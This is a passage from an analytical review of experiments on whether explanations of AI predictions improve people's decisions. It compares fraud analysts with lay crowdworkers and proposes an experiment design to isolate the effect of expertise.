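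On ordinary apartments, people followed a simple model with visible coefficients no more closely than a complex model with hidden coefficients. The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less. The exception was the experiment in which participants estimated all the prices themselves before learning about the model.

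Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Among those participants, seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This supports the distraction explanation and suggests that a warning about an unusual case can be more useful than a description of the model.

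### Recent results

These experiments are six to eight years old, and written explanations have since become common. Results from 2026 are still mixed on whether explanations help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% interval from no change to a 33% increase. The gain was 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. Participants didn't become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice.

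*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Bansal and colleagues. Participants followed the AI more often when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't change meaningfully.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used three stages like those in the fraud experiments. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose substantially when the AI's answer appeared but did not improve further with the explanation (p = 0.96). Average confidence stayed at about 3.6 when the answer appeared and rose to 3.8 with the explanation.

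If explanations make people more accurate, a gain of 2 to 4 points would fit much of this evidence. It would also fit the results of both fraud experiments, which were too small to detect a gain of that size.

### Professionals and lay participants side by side

The table compares explanations with the model's score or prediction alone.

| Outcome | Fraud analysts | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
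| Accuracy | No significant change in 2021 or 2024 | No significant change (Weerts and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues); 6 points higher (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| Time | No significant change in 2021; 14–16 seconds slower with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP in 2024 | Inconclusive (Weerts and colleagues) |
| Reliance | No direct measure | More acceptance of wrong advice on two of three tasks (Bansal and colleagues); less correction of a large error in three of four experiments (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |
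| Confidence and trust | "I'm sure" answers rose from 24% to 27–36% in 2024 | Trust rose from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5 (Buçinca and colleagues); confidence in the model rose in one of two experiments (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |

Professionals and lay people were most alike in how they felt. Explanations tended to make both groups more positive about their decisions or the model, whether or not their decisions improved. In the first apartment experiment, participants' confidence in the simple model with visible coefficients was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

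Time is the hardest outcome to compare. In Bansal and colleagues' study, about 30% of the participants who mentioned using explanations on the reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. The researchers did not analyze speed, but the claim is plausible because highlights can show readers what to skip. The fraud analysts' list only gave them more to read, so their slowdown may be due more to the layout than to their profession.

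### Whether explanations sway lay people more than professionals

Non-experts have good reason to depend more on a model because they are less able to tell when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites earlier research in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on models. Bansal and colleagues' results on the beer reviews and law school questions also fit the idea that explanations persuade lay people even when the advice is bad.

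But lay people often ignore AI. Bansal and colleagues analyzed 409 participants' descriptions of how they used the AI and found that 22% had mostly made their own decisions. The share was 11% for the law school questions, 23% for the beer reviews and 30% for the book reviews. The participants came from the same marketplace, so the task probably had a large effect on how much they used the AI. If lay people's use of AI varies this much between tasks, a difference between crowdworkers reading reviews and analysts checking payments is only weak evidence that expertise matters.

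Lay people can also rely on a model too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answer, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, so they probably rejected a lot of correct advice. Participants who estimated apartment prices in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments would also have made smaller errors on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model.

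The professionals did not ignore the explanations either. In 2024, the explanations made them slower and more confident. The three analysts used the lists as pointers, dropped them or double-checked them, and crowdworkers behaved in similar ways. Some skimmed the highlights, some ignored the AI, and a few used its explanations to check its reasoning. One of them wrote that they became more cautious about the AI's advice because it sometimes focused on the wrong points.

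Unlike Bansal and colleagues' AI, the fraud model gave no recommendation, so the fraud experiments can't show whether explanations made analysts accept more bad advice. The explanations may still have influenced the analysts even though accuracy didn't change. The crowdworkers' average accuracy hardly changed either, even on tasks where explanations improved some answers and worsened others.

The apartment experiments suggest that explanations might distract analysts rather than persuade them or leave them indifferent. If the drop in recall with explanations in 2024 was real, the six extra lines may have distracted analysts from something odd elsewhere in the payment, just as the coefficients seem to have distracted people from the extra bathrooms. Experience might protect analysts from this, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

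Lay participants and fraud analysts may differ more in how they respond to meaningless explanations. Highlighting random words helped participants in the fake hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, but a list of random features didn't measurably help the fraud analysts. Yet random highlights might make any reader slow down and read more carefully, and the analysts were already reading carefully when they had only the data.

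### Whether crowd studies overstate the benefit

The crowd studies above don't fit well with Amarasinghe and colleagues' reasonable warning that simplified experiments, including those with crowdworkers, may overestimate what explanations can do. Bansal and colleagues found no gain, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some harm. Buçinca and colleagues found a gain of 6 points, which is no larger than the gain in Jesus and colleagues' experiment with professionals. There, the explanation arms beat the score arm by 5 to 9 points, though the difference was not significant.

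Some studies make explanations look better than they are, but for reasons that also apply to studies of professionals. The experiment with anaesthesiologists, for example, had no arm in which participants saw the prediction without an explanation.

Explanations can also look useful because the model is much more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies, including the anaesthesia, meal and apartment experiments, in which the model alone did better than people working with it. In such studies, anything that makes people follow the model more closely will usually raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

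Suppose the task is a yes-or-no decision and the model is right with probability a. An explanation makes people k percentage points more likely to follow the model, regardless of whether it is right. They gain k points when it is right and lose k points when it is wrong, so

change in accuracy = a × k − (1 − a) × k = (2a − 1) × k

In the meal experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time (a = 0.75). If the explanations had made participants 12 points more likely to follow the AI, accuracy would have risen by 0.5 × 12 = 6 points, which is the gain that Buçinca and colleagues found. They don't show that this happened, but it would also explain why participants with explanations were right 74% of the time, about as often as if they had copied all of the AI's answers.

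The possible gain of this kind is smaller in the review band. If half the payments were fraudulent, as in 2021, and the advice were right 60% of the time, making analysts 12 points more likely to follow it would raise their accuracy by only (0.6 − 0.4) × 12 = 2.4 points. Even if professionals and lay people responded to explanations in the same way, the lay study would therefore report a larger benefit because its model was better.

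### What differs besides expertise

The table shows how much else changes between the studies.

| | Participants | What the model provided | People compared with the model | What the researchers randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud experiment, 2024 | 3 | A score from 500 to 617 | Analysts at least as good | Payments |
| SHAP and income (Weerts and colleagues) | 102 | A positive prediction and its confidence | No test of people alone | Nothing, since students saw each case both ways |
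| Reviews and law questions (Bansal and colleagues) | About 100 per condition | A recommended answer and its confidence | About equal | People |
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 102 | A recommended answer | 46% against 75% | People |
| Apartments, first experiment (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | 1,250 | A predicted price | Average error of $331,000 against $200,000 | People |

Bansal and colleagues' study is the closest match to the fraud experiments in how accurate the model was relative to the participants, and it also found no gain from explanations. This suggests that the benefit of explanations depends on how good the model is compared with the person. Expertise affects the result indirectly, because experts are more likely to be as good as the model. Experts might therefore benefit from following an excellent model more closely, and novices from ignoring a poor one.

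How the model presents its advice could matter just as much. "Legitimate, 63% confident" gives people an answer to accept, so an explanation can act as an argument for that answer. With a score of 560, the analyst has to work out what the number implies, and the red and green lines give reasons for both sides. Crowdworkers might be harder to persuade if they saw only a score like this, and analysts might be easier to persuade if they saw a firm recommendation.

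The studies also paid participants differently. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct answer on the reviews, plus 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. Buçinca and colleagues paid everyone $5, and the apartment buyers also got a fixed amount. People with nothing to gain from an extra correct answer may not bother to check an explanation, which would make them look easier to persuade. Fraud analysts have professional reasons to be careful, but they also have a queue of other payments to get through.

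The samples also limit how widely the results apply. The fraud experiments tested three people on hundreds of payments, so their results may not apply to other analysts. Bansal and colleagues' results may not apply to other items, because they tested hundreds of people on the same few. The difference between their results for beer and book reviews shows how much the choice of items can matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested thousands of people, but their finding about large errors depends on one or two invented apartments in each experiment.

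Assigning each person to a single condition also prevents them from carrying habits from one condition to the next, as the fraud analysts may have done. Because the studies differ in so many ways, the published results don't show whether expertise changed how people responded to explanations.

### An experiment that would isolate expertise

To find out, researchers would have to give professional analysts and lay people the same payments, screens and instructions. Bansal and colleagues make a similar suggestion, and cite a trivia quiz that had both expert and novice players. In a fraud study, everyone could first review payments using only the data, which would show how well each group does without help. They would then review some payments with the model's score and others with the score and an explanation. Following the design of Weerts and colleagues' second experiment, half of each group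 would see a given payment with its explanation and the other half without one, so that both conditions contain the same payments.

The result of interest is a difference between two differences:

effect of expertise = (analysts' accuracy with explanation − with score) − (lay accuracy with explanation − with score)

If explanations raised accuracy by 1 point for analysts and 5 points for lay people, the effect of expertise would be −4 points. The researchers should calculate the same difference for recall, time, confidence and money lost.

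If accuracy is about 82%, each group would have to make about 1,000 decisions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference at the 10% significance level. Lay people are easier to recruit, so their group could be much larger. The analysts would then need to make only about 500 decisions per condition, as many as in the 2024 experiment.

Reviewing more payments would not make up for having too few analysts, however. Suppose the true effect of an explanation varies from one analyst to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average for three analysts would then have a standard error of about 3 points, however many payments they reviewed. With 30 analysts, it would be about 1 point. A study of three analysts could show how those three differ from lay people, but not how professionals in general differ from them.

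The lay group would need some training to understand the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues began with ten practice apartments and showed participants the real price after each estimate. A similar session could teach the lay group what the payment details mean. Both groups should learn that about 15% of the payments are fraudulent, and both should earn the same bonus for good decisions so that differences in pay don't affect the comparison.

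Privacy would be a serious obstacle, because a retailer can't hand addresses and card histories to online workers. The researchers could hide or replace these details, but they would have to do the same for the analysts, who might then lose some clues that their experience helps them interpret. Hiring novices under the same confidentiality rules as the analysts would avoid this problem but cost much more.

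Even if both groups used the same model, lay people would probably be less accurate than the model and analysts about as accurate, so lay people would have more to gain from following its advice. The researchers could check for this by comparing the groups on payments that they judged about equally well without help. They could also control how accurate the advice is. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which participants predicted whether university students would drop out, limited the training of a model that would otherwise have been more than 95% accurate, so that it was right only 73% of the time.

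The three analysts in the fraud experiments also had experience with both fraud and this retailer's review system. Adding a group of analysts from other companies would show which kind of experience matters. If these analysts responded to explanations as the lay group did, any difference between the original three and the lay group would probably be due to familiarity with the system, and a new analyst might need time with the system more than knowledge of fraud.
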